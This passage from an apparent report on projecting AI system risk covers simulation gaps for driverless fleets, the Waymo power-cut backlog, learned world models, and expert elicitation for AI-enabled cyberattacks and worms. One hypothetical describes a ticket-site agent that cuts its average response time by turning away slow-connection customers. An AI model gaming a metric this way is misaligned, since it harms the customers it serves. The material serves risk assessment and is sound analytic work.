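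The biggest gap is that AUROC and accuracy count all wrong answers equally, while a risk projection must also include the damage each one would do. Suppose the reviewing model accepts 50 mistaken accounts in a test. If 49 concern the wording of a log entry and one would corrupt every booking, the acceptance rate is almost no guide to the risk. A method could even improve its score by predicting the harmless mistakes better while still missing the dangerous one.

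The ticket company can add this information by letting each accepted mistake take effect on a copy of the site and recording whether it does nothing, slows the pages or loses bookings. It should do this under sale traffic as well as quiet-night traffic.

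## Simulating the whole system and finding what the simulation leaves out

The operator of a thousand driverless cars can't copy the city they drive in, as the ticket company can copy its website to let a bad change take effect there. To find out what the cars would do together in a power cut, the operator has to simulate the cars, the roads and the staff on a computer.

Feedback is the main thing a simulation adds to tests of parts. When engineers test a driving model on recorded video, a steering mistake has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop simulation, the mistake moves the car, the view changes, and the next decision starts from a worse position. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared the two and found that scores on recorded data predicted closed-loop results poorly, even more so than earlier work had suggested.

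A simulation also lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and it tracks queues and backlogs, which people estimate poorly. But it can produce only the kinds of trouble that its designers made possible.

### A fleet that asks for help

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars (all the numbers here are invented). A car that is unsure what to do stops and asks a remote operator. Each car asks once every 100 minutes on average, so the operators receive about 10 requests a minute. Each request takes one minute, so 10 operators are busy on average, and the company keeps 15 on duty to handle surges. If the cars ask independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about one second.

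Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and each car asks every 10 minutes. The operators now receive 100 requests a minute and can answer 15, so the queue at first grows by 85 a minute. It grows more slowly later, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If *W* is the number of cars standing still, it changes each minute by about

(1,000 − *W*)/10 − 15.

*W* starts at zero, reaches about 540 after 10 minutes and 810 after 30, and levels off at 850. By then each car waits almost an hour for an answer.

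A simulation in which the cars send requests independently, at the usual average of 10 a minute, never shows this. The chance of 100 requests in a given minute is about 5 in 10⁶³, so running the simulation for longer wouldn't help. Better data on the average rate wouldn't help either. Even if a year's records included a nine-hour power cut with 100 requests a minute throughout, the average would rise only to 10.1.

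Experience with small power cuts could also mislead the company, which could handle a dozen local ones without trouble and learn almost nothing about a citywide one. If a cut affects 50 cars, the fleet sends 14.5 requests a minute and the operators just keep up. With 56 or more cars, they fall behind and the queue keeps growing.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example in the fleet simulation | Remedy |
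|---|---|---|
| Wrong input value | A request really takes 1.2 minutes | Measure it |
| Structural model error | Stopped cars never block other cars | Add the missing process |
| Missing dependence | Each car asks for help independently | Add shared causes, such as power cuts |
| Thin tails | Power cuts almost never last a day | Fit the longest cuts as well as the average |
| No adaptation | Operators work the same way however long the queue | Observe people under pressure and let their behaviour change |

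Structural model error comes from a model's form or from what it omits, so better input values cannot remove it. Ignoring dependence, assuming thin tails and failing to allow for adaptation are often structural errors too, but it helps to look for them separately because their remedies differ.

The tail of a probability distribution covers its most extreme values, and a thin tail makes those values very rare. Suppose power cuts last two hours on average. Under an exponential distribution, a common choice for waiting times, one cut in about 160,000 lasts more than a day. Under a Pareto distribution with the same average and a minimum of one hour, one in 576 does. The two distributions can look similar in a short record of ordinary power cuts, but their probabilities for cuts longer than a day, which matter most, differ by a factor of nearly 300.

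Adaptation can make the result better or worse. Operators who see a long queue might answer in 30 seconds instead of a minute, which doubles the number of cars they help but probably also increases their mistakes. A company that sees a forecast of short waits might employ fewer operators, which would make the forecast wrong. A software update to the AI system may also change how often every car asks for help.

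### Model-land

*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses the term "model-land" for an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. People enter it when they run a simulation many times, count how often something goes wrong, and treat that share as the real probability. Inside model-land, nobody can discuss a "Big Surprise", the paper's term for an important event that the model cannot produce. In the fleet example, 5 in 10⁶³ is the correct probability only for a world without power cuts.

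Climate models, for example, produced a range that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the global average temperature in 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the real chance was only about two-thirds, which raises the chance of a result outside the range from 10% to about 33%. The scientists who made this judgment had worked on the models themselves, and they still thought the models' flaws mattered more than all the uncertainty the models accounted for.

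Thompson and Smith describe two ways to judge whether a model's results hold in the real world. In "weather-like" tasks, such as the fleet company's forecast of requests on an ordinary Tuesday, forecasters soon learn what happened, so they can test the model repeatedly on events it has not seen. In "climate-like" tasks, such as the company's forecast for a major earthquake, the outcome comes too late or too rarely for that, so they have to rely on how well the model reproduces the past and on expert judgement of its flaws.

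Thompson and Smith warn that adding detail to a complicated model can make it less accurate, because each addition interacts with everything else and makes the model harder to calibrate. They prefer to ask whether a model is good enough for a particular decision. For example, they found that forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan were reliable several days ahead, which was long enough for a network of aid charities that has 72 hours to decide whether and how to spend emergency money. When a forecast doesn't help with the decision, they advise leaving it out of the discussion, even if it is the best one available.

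### How a tiny error can ruin a forecast

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, show how badly a small structural error can mislead. They imagine a pond in which *r* is the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold. With *q* short for *r*(1 − *r*), a forecaster believes that next week's value will be

4*q*,

but the true rule, with its terms rearranged, is

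3.92*q* + 0.32*q*².

Given the same *r*, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. The difference grows when each week's result feeds into the next. Starting with the pond 30% full, the two rules give:

| Week | Forecaster's rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

The fish population is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting value also grow quickly. Forecasters usually handle this by running the model from many slightly different starting values and reporting a probability for each outcome. Frigg and colleagues did this with 1,024 starting values. Under the true rule, the probabilities remained a good guide. Under the forecaster's rule, they matched the true ones fairly well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped with them after eight. By then, the forecaster had nearly ruled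 out what actually happened and was confident of other outcomes.

Replacing the 4 with another number would not turn the forecaster's rule into the true one, because the forecaster's rule has no *q*² term. Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model (one in which effects are not proportional to causes) compromises its ability to produce probabilities fit for decisions. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the better-known butterfly effect, which comes from small errors in the starting value.

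Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that structural errors can ruin a forecast. About a week before Hurricane Sandy reached New York, for example, one leading weather model accurately predicted its landfall, while another predicted that it would head out to sea. But the three dispute that structural errors normally ruin the forecasts of nonlinear models, and they make two main objections.

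Frigg and colleagues support their general claim with results about structural stability. Roughly, a model is structurally stable if all sufficiently similar models behave in the same qualitative way. Nabergall and colleagues object that a model counts as unstable if even one similar model behaves differently, even when all the others give almost identical forecasts. They add that instability doesn't determine how large the errors become, and give the solar system as an example of an unstable system that astronomers predict extremely well.

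They also object to the fish example. They prove that a modeller can add any function to a rule like the forecaster's and, by scaling that function down enough, keep the one-week error as small as desired. Almost any behaviour, including a disastrous one, can therefore come from some "similar" rule, so finding such a rule is not evidence that the errors scientists actually make behave like that. They want people to judge each model by its record, and they reject the idea that every user of a nonlinear model must first prove it safe from the effect. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) reply that these criticisms fail and restate their claim for structurally unstable models.

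The fish example shows that a nearly correct model can give confident but wrong probabilities. It doesn't show how often this happens, and on that question Nabergall and colleagues have the better argument. Their advice to judge by the evidence works well for ordinary days, when the fleet company can check its forecasts every evening. It helps much less with a citywide power cut, because the company may have no record to judge by. The fleet's forecast also fails within the first minute, as soon as requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, so the error has nothing to do with chaos.

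### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut across about a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had failed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in these requests and then a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

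Waymo later told a city hearing that about 70 people are available at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 per person. The invented fleet has 67 cars per operator, but the comparison means little unless we know how often Waymo's cars request help. A Waymo lawyer declined to tell state regulators how many cars had stalled because of the delays and called the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026).

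CBS News reported that the mobile phone network also went down, which Waymo's post does not mention, and that cars lost contact with the company. Most pulled over and parked, but the city heard of 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also reported the loss of mobile networks. The power cut would then be a common cause that both increased the cars' need for help and made help harder to reach.

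Other problems slowed the recovery. Some robotaxis blocked others, and a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that such a jam is hard to clear if remote staff treat each car separately. City officials struggled to reach Waymo, and one spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Police had to help move cars at four or more intersections.

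Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' own software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure". If that is right, even a perfect simulation of a single car would have missed it. These accounts don't include what Waymo had simulated beforehand, so we can't conclude from the event that a simulation failed. But it does show that a real fleet can be overloaded in the same way as the invented one.

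Waymo has since dealt with one shared cause by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In July 2026, after Fourth of July gridlock involving Waymo's cars, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

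### Simulated and real driving

A driving simulation can miss failures that happen on the road, which leads to false confidence, or produce failures that never happen there, which are false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of differences between simulation and road. Nearly all the studies included some measurement or check, but only 61 used more than one kind, such as what the sensors detect, how the car moves and whether it crashes. Even those 61 do not establish which differences change a test's result, and a simulated street can look more realistic without predicting crashes any better.

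An earlier paper, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), compared verdicts directly. It tested a small model car on indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy of the rooms. One of the two driving systems used a camera and a single neural network, and the other used a laser sensor and separate software for detecting obstacles and planning a path. In a third type of test, called mixed reality, the real car drove on a real floor while a computer inserted virtual objects into its sensor data.

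| Driving system and track | Real failures | Simulated failures | Mixed-reality failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Laser, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The same simulator was therefore too optimistic about one system and too pessimistic about the other on the same track, so a company could not correct it by adding a fixed safety margin. When the researchers gave the laser system the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track too. Its failures had come from detecting obstacles, which the simulation had made too easy. The numbers of runs are small, and a model car in a room differs greatly from a taxi in traffic, but the differences in the results are too large to be chance.

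*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports similar problems from people who test driverless systems. Participants described shadows, lighting and sensor effects that are hard or expensive to simulate. One noted that a driving model can behave differently after engineers compress it to run on a car's computer. A simulation of the original model would miss that change.

*Sim2Val* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It took events from real test drives, such as intersections and stops, replayed two seconds of each and simulated the next eight. Measurements such as the distance to the nearest other road user were highly correlated between the real and simulated versions. With such a correlation, a company can get a more precise estimate from a few real tests by measuring the simulator's average error on those tests, then using it to correct the average of a much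 larger set of simulated events. With a correlation of 0.9 and unlimited simulation, this could cut the variance of the estimate by up to 81%, about as much as running five times as many real tests. But the correction comes from ordinary events a few seconds long, and it may be wrong for crashes or for a jam that lasts all evening.

### Simulators that learn from video

Some newer simulators are learned world models, AI systems that generate video of what would happen next if the car took a given path. They learn from recordings of real driving, almost all of which end safely.

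*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested the effect of this on 100 scenes from dashcam videos of real accidents. Each model received an image from shortly before the crash and the path the car went on to take. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of the scenes, respectively. In the other generated videos, the car left the path it had been given, the other vehicle kept pace so that the gap never closed, or a van vanished.

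The researchers then trained a model on a roughly even mix of ordinary driving and accident videos. The new model generated the collision in 86% of the same scenes. In another test, a van approached a pedestrian dummy that was crossing the road, and the researchers used each model's videos to choose between braking and driving on. The new model's videos led to braking every time, compared with 30% of the time for Vista's. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model's videos led to needless braking in 10% of decisions, while Vista's never did.

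This is direct evidence that a simulator can underestimate danger because of what its data omit. But the corrected model still doesn't give reliable crash probabilities, because it also generated collisions in 4 of 50 safe clips (8%) that resembled the accident videos. If one such clip in 10,000 really ended in a crash, counting the generated crashes would overestimate the risk by a factor of about 800. The model is useful for comparing two actions in the same scene, because the same bias affects both.

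Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics and car maker, used its own world model to compare six versions of its driving software. According to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the simulated ranking matched the ranking from tests with real vehicles, with absolute correlations of 0.88 for dangerous lane changes and 0.84 for braking too late. With only six versions, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. A correct ranking also doesn't establish the level of risk, because a simulator that missed nine in ten dangerous lane changes could still put all six versions in the right order.

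### Language models as simulated people

The people in a system are harder to simulate than the machines, and a company might use a language model to simulate them. The ticket company could give a model descriptions of 1,000 customers, each with a budget and a reason to travel, add that the page has stopped loading, and record what each simulated customer does.

Before relying on the result, the company should compare it with what real customers did in a past outage, checking the full range of behavior as well as the average. Suppose 99% of real customers try twice and 1% use software that tries 200 times. That 1% makes about half of all the attempts. A language model that plays a typical customer 1,000 times would miss about half the load, even though almost every simulated customer behaved realistically.

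Too little variety can also exaggerate the danger. Real customers might wait from five seconds to five minutes before trying again. If the simulated ones all wait 30 seconds, their attempts arrive together and overwhelm a site that could have handled the real customers. Using several models may add some variety, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the company would also have to check whether its models do.

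Agreement with surveys would be weaker evidence than agreement with the outage records. A model might accurately predict what people say they would do when a page stops loading, but they may behave quite differently in a real sale. The company should also test the model on a change that wasn't in its data, such as a new message asking customers to wait. If real customers respond to the message and simulated ones don't, the simulation can't help the company choose between messages, however well it reproduced the earlier outage.

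### When simulations overstate the risk

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording and add the car under test. The recorded drivers follow their old paths whatever the test car does. If the test car slows down a little earlier than the original car did, the driver behind runs into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these unrealistic crashes "ghost" collisions and reports far fewer of them when the simulated traffic can react.

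Cautious assumptions also add up. Suppose the fleet company is unsure of three numbers and chooses a pessimistic value for each: cars send a request every five minutes in a power cut, each request takes two minutes, and only ten operators are at work. Each value is possible, but together they raise the wait from 57 minutes to more than three hours. The company may reasonably run this case to see how bad things could get, but it shouldn't report the result as the wait it expects.

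The largest overestimates may come from leaving out recovery. In the invented fleet, 850 cars block the road because each one waits where it stopped until an operator answers. If each car instead pulled over and parked after five minutes without an answer, only about 75 would block the road at any time once the queue had settled, because 15 cars a minute make a new request. An operator might also tell every car in a district to treat dark lights as four-way stops, which would answer hundreds of requests at once. Most of Waymo's cars did pull over, and a simulation without that step would have predicted a much worse jam.

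### Checking a simulation

The first check is to predict events that played no part in building the simulation. The fleet company could hold back its records of 20 busy periods and use the simulation to produce, for each period, a range that should contain the longest queue 90% of the time. About 18 of the 20 real queues should fall within their ranges. If only 12 do, the 90% figure is too high, since chance alone would produce a result that bad less than once in 2,000 tries. The held-back events should include the most extreme ones on record, because predicting small power cuts well is little evidence that the simulation can predict large ones.

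Next, the company should vary the structure of the simulation as well as its inputs. Suppose it makes requests up to 20% more frequent and up to 20% longer. In the worst case, 14.4 operators are busy on average and the typical wait is under two minutes, so 15 operators still look sufficient. No combination of inputs in that range produces the collapse, but one structural change, a power cut that affects all the cars, does. The results from several structures can't be combined into a probability because, as Thompson and Smith point out, there are endlessly many possible structures and nobody knows how to choose a representative sample.

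The third check is to inject faults, separately and together. Suppose the company responds to the simulated power cut by planning for 100 operators. The table shows how many cars are standing still ten minutes after each fault begins, if each car waits until someone answers:

| Fault | 15 operators | 100 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights fail | 540 | 90 |
| Phone network fails | 95 | 95 |
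| Both fail | 630 | 630 |

The extra operators solve the first problem but don't help when the faults combine, because the cars can't reach them. A company that tested only one fault at a time would pay for the operators and believe it was safe. Letting the cars park without permission would help in all three cases.

The company can then compare independent models. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, searched for roads on which lane-keeping software would leave its lane. When they searched with one simulator, only 47% of the failures occurred in all three simulators they used. When they searched with two simulators at once, 70% did. The remaining failures may be false alarms, so searching with two simulators saves engineers from chasing problems that exist in only one.

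Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence of safety when they all leave out the same thing. Three simulators without wet reflections will all miss any failure those reflections cause in the car, just as three similar safeguards can miss the same bad change. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be real if only that simulator includes its cause. Engineers should find out why the simulators disagree before they dismiss the failure.

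Finally, the company should list what the simulation omits and judge which way each omission pushes the result:

| Left out of the fleet simulation | Likely effect on the projected risk |
|---|---|
| The phone network fails in the same power cut | Too low |
| Stopped cars block other cars and fire engines | Too low |
| Tired operators make more mistakes | Too low |
| Cars park themselves after a long wait | Too high |
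| Operators answer a whole district at once | Too high |
| Police move stopped cars | Too high |

The three entries on each side don't necessarily cancel out. The company can estimate the effect of some of them by adding a rough version to the simulation, as with the five-minute parking rule, and comparing the results. If a rough addition changes the answer tenfold, refining it is more useful than calculating the request rate to another decimal place.

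## Using expert judgement where tests and simulations run out

The driverless-car company can simulate a power cut that also brings down the phone network, but it can't learn from the simulation how often the two will fail together. If there is no record of such an event, somebody has to estimate its frequency. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get such estimates, with set questions, written reasons and a rule for combining the answers.

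### Rough estimates for many hazards

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a framework for covering a wide range of harms roughly instead of a few precisely. Assessors work through four kinds of "aspect":

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as cybersecurity;
- affordances, the inputs, tools and surroundings through which the system can act;
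- impact domains, where the harm would occur, such as public infrastructure.

For each aspect, assessors suppose it reaches the highest plausible level while the others stay the same, then ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence as well as from incompetence. For example, the ticket site's agent might misread a graph, or it might skilfully improve its average response time by turning away customers with slow connections.

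Assessors then trace causal pathways in both directions. They might work forwards from the agent's permission to change settings, asking where it could lead, and backwards from lost bookings, asking what would have to happen first. A pathway found in only one direction suggests that the search in the other direction was incomplete.

Assessors give each scenario a severity band from 1 to 6 and a likelihood band from 0 to 8. The top likelihood band covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Assessors also record their evidence and assumptions, and how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong.

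Assessors don't have to consider interactions, but the deeper versions of the assessment include a matrix that prompts them to consider each pair of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend examining combinations of three or more only when someone already knows of a threat or thinks of one, because there are too many combinations to go through.

The final report shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, which stops milder scenarios from diluting a severe one. But this approach also hides how risks add up, because 100 equally serious scenarios get the same level as one.

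The framework also pushes the result up by keeping the highest well-justified estimate when assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons. Suppose four assessors make independent errors, as often high as low, and are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The highest estimate will then typically be about ten times too high.

Wisakanto and colleagues report helpful comments from expert reviewers but no test of whether separate assessors put the same system in the same bands. They accept that results may not be perfectly reproducible. Researchers could test this fairly simply by giving two teams the same system and documents and comparing their bands before the teams talk to each other.

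### From benchmark scores to money lost

The research organisation SaferAI chose depth over breadth. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

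They use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, to split the chance of success into as many as 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Incident data and case studies provide starting values for attackers who get no real help from AI.

Experts then estimate how each value would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Both benchmarks are imperfect proxies. For example, neither tests an AI model's ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

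Human experts provided estimates for only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, and for each estimate they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five different experts.

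To combine the answers, a computer fits a probability distribution to each estimate. It then repeatedly picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the damage. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one of the ticket company's experts thinks each of the three safeguards independently misses 10% of bad changes, and another thinks each misses 50%. The chance that all three miss the same change is 0.1% by the first expert's figures and 12.5% by the second's, which average 6.3%. Averaging the experts' figures for each safeguard first would give 30% per safeguard and only 2.7% for all three.

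In seven of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. An imagined AI that could solve every benchmark task increased it further. On the ransomware model, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the humans' estimate of the total increase in damage could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

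Murray and colleagues therefore suspect the simulated experts underestimate the total. The human estimates could also be too high, because nobody has yet checked either set against real incidents.

In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the drop probably comes from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the models calculate the average as

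(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

Suppose an attack without AI does between $1 million and $49 million of damage, with a best guess of $4 million and an average of $11 million. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of $5 million with AI but a range of only $3 million to $7 million, the average is $5 million. The best guess has risen by a quarter, but the average has fallen by more than half because the range no longer includes very costly attacks.

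Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The models hold defences constant as AI improves, which would tend to make the projected damage too high.

### A hidden condition on the ticket site

SaferAI represents each model as a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes and arrows in which the probabilities in each box depend on the boxes that point to it. The ticket company could use a small network to account for an unusual traffic surge that its test averages don't show separately.

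In this network, arrows lead from "traffic surge" to the number of bad changes and to each of the three safeguards. During a surge, the agent makes more mistakes because it has seen few similar situations. The reviewing model judges changes by normal traffic, the approver is busy with other problems, and the rollback can't tell errors caused by the surge from errors caused by the change. Suppose experts and past records give these figures:

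| | Normal traffic | Surge | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes a year | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Reviewing model misses | 5% | 25% | 10% |
| Approver misses | 4% | 28% | 10% |
| Rollback fails | 2% | 34% | 10% |
| All three miss | 0.004% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Harmful changes a year | 0.003 | 0.595 | 0.6 |

Each safeguard still misses one bad change in ten overall. An analyst who multiplied the averages in the last column would project 0.1 harmful changes a year. The network gives 0.6, even though it treats the safeguards as independent once the traffic is known.

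The network can also show how one miss changes the outlook for the next safeguard. If the reviewing model misses a bad change, the chance that a surge is under way rises from 25% to 62.5%. The approver's chance of missing the change is then 19% instead of 10%. If the approver misses it too, the rollback's chance of failing is 31%. Multiplying these updated figures gives the same answer as the table:

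0.1 × 0.19 × 0.31 ≈ 0.006.

A beta-factor model could produce the same total, but it would not show that almost all the harm happens during surges. If the company knew this, it could postpone non-urgent changes until traffic returns to normal. Leaving out a hidden condition can also make a projection too high. For example, the approver might take extra care during a surge and catch changes that the other safeguards miss.

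### Errors from splitting a risk into parts

The same problem affects any long chain of events. Suppose harm requires ten steps, and an expert who considers them separately gives each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the ten figures gives about one in 1,000. But an attacker who has completed several steps is probably skilled, or has found a weak target. If each step after the first has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the true figure is 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about one in five.

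Murray and colleagues reduce this error by asking for the chance of each step given success in the previous one. This is enough if no step can succeed unless all the earlier ones have. But they say in their post that the models still combine the risk factors as if they were independent, which leaves out some important links. For example, a more profitable attack will probably attract more attackers.

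A projection can also be too low because it follows only one of many routes to harm. SaferAI's models don't include alternative routes within an attack or new kinds of attack, and its nine models together don't cover all cyber risk.

Splitting a risk into many items can cause the opposite error. Wisakanto and colleagues note that people have trouble telling very low probabilities apart. Suppose an expert gives each of 40 unlikely scenarios a 1% chance because smaller numbers feel meaningless. If no two of the scenarios can happen together, the total estimated chance is 40%. If the true chance of each is one in 2,000, the total should be 2%, so the estimate is 20 times too high. The psychological experiments on divided lists suggest that people do make errors of this kind.

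Overlapping scenarios also inflate the total. The aspects in Wisakanto and colleagues' framework overlap by design, so the same outage could appear under both the agent's planning ability and its access to the servers, and adding the two entries would count it twice. Reporting only the highest level avoids this.

A reader commenting on SaferAI's post argued that experts would do better if asked directly for the total yearly damage, because they could then consider how attackers respond to profits and defenders to losses. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. It acknowledged that the gain might be lost when the narrow answers are recombined. The reader objected that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they must disagree with the model that connects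 the narrow answers to the total.

Agreement on the parts can hide disagreement about the model, but a single total doesn't show the ticket company which safeguard to fix. It is better to ask experts for both, and to investigate if the total differs greatly from what the parts imply.

### Estimating one risk in several ways

Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer, and they studied worms that destroy or encrypt data. The main obstacle to making one is developing what they call an elite exploit, which lets the worm take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. They asked what would happen if a freely available AI model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time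 work.

| Source of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks since 2009 | About a 13% chance a year of a worm causing at least $1 billion of damage; about $1 billion a year on average |
| Model of attackers' ability, willingness and damage | AI adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year from the first major attack |
| Direct estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 | AI roughly triples it |
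| Direct estimates of total damage in 2026 | AI raises it two to five times, to tens of billions of dollars |

The model's 90% ranges were wide, with the top between 10 and 100 times the bottom. The agreement between the estimates is also weaker than it seems. The 17 to 21 experts and forecasters in each survey round had read a draft of Halstead and Righetti's analysis before they answered. Halstead and Righetti also supplied the model's damage figures, from $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, so the experts' versions of the model all used the same figures. Although the respondents' totals were similar, they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level attackers were.

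The historical figure comes from only two attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. Two attacks in about 16 years are compatible with a true rate from one every 65 years to nearly one every two years. The direct estimates imply that even without better AI, worms would do at least a few billion dollars of damage a year, well above the historical average. Those estimates could be too high, but a short record can easily miss the worst events. Halstead and Righetti think either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage with modest changes. One such attack a century would add $1 billion a year to the average, and a 16-year record would probably not contain one.

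### Checking the experts

An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Murray and colleagues could not test this because nobody knew the right answers. They checked instead whether each expert gave wider ranges when their answers were further from the group's average, although an expert who disagrees with the group may be the only one who is right. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some seemed much more aware than others that they might be wrong. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the value for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting figure.

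The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts' judgements by how well they answer questions with known answers. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, without looking anything up, and give a range for each. The method scores how often an expert's ranges contain the known answers and how narrow the ranges are. It gives more weight to experts with better scores and can exclude the worst.

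The ticket company could test an expert by asking for 90% ranges for facts about ten past outages, such as how many customers each one affected. If only four of the ten ranges contain the right answer, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than once in 6,000 such tests.

Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies. They set the experts' weights using some of the known questions and checked the results on the rest. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a score that combined calibration and narrowness. Its advantage came from narrower ranges, since its calibration was somewhat worse. The known questions also need to resemble the real ones, because an expert who remembers past outages well may still be a poor judge of a failure that has never happened.

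Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also expected slower progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so the error was not limited to one question.

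The worm survey may be another case of forecasts that put AI progress too late. The median expert expected AI to give hackers the ability the survey specified in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed a large improvement in developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met the survey's condition, because no version without strong safeguards is publicly available, but they now consider both forecasts conservative. Superforecasters were further off than experts on the Olympiad but seem to have been closer on exploits, so neither group is clearly the better choice.

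These forecasts underestimated AI's abilities, not the harm it would cause. Someone who expects a dangerous ability later than it arrives will also project its harm too late, but may still overestimate the damage.

### Language models as forecasters

Researchers often measure forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports 2024 results from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121. The best language models scored 0.136, or 0.122 on market questions when they could see the crowd's forecast.

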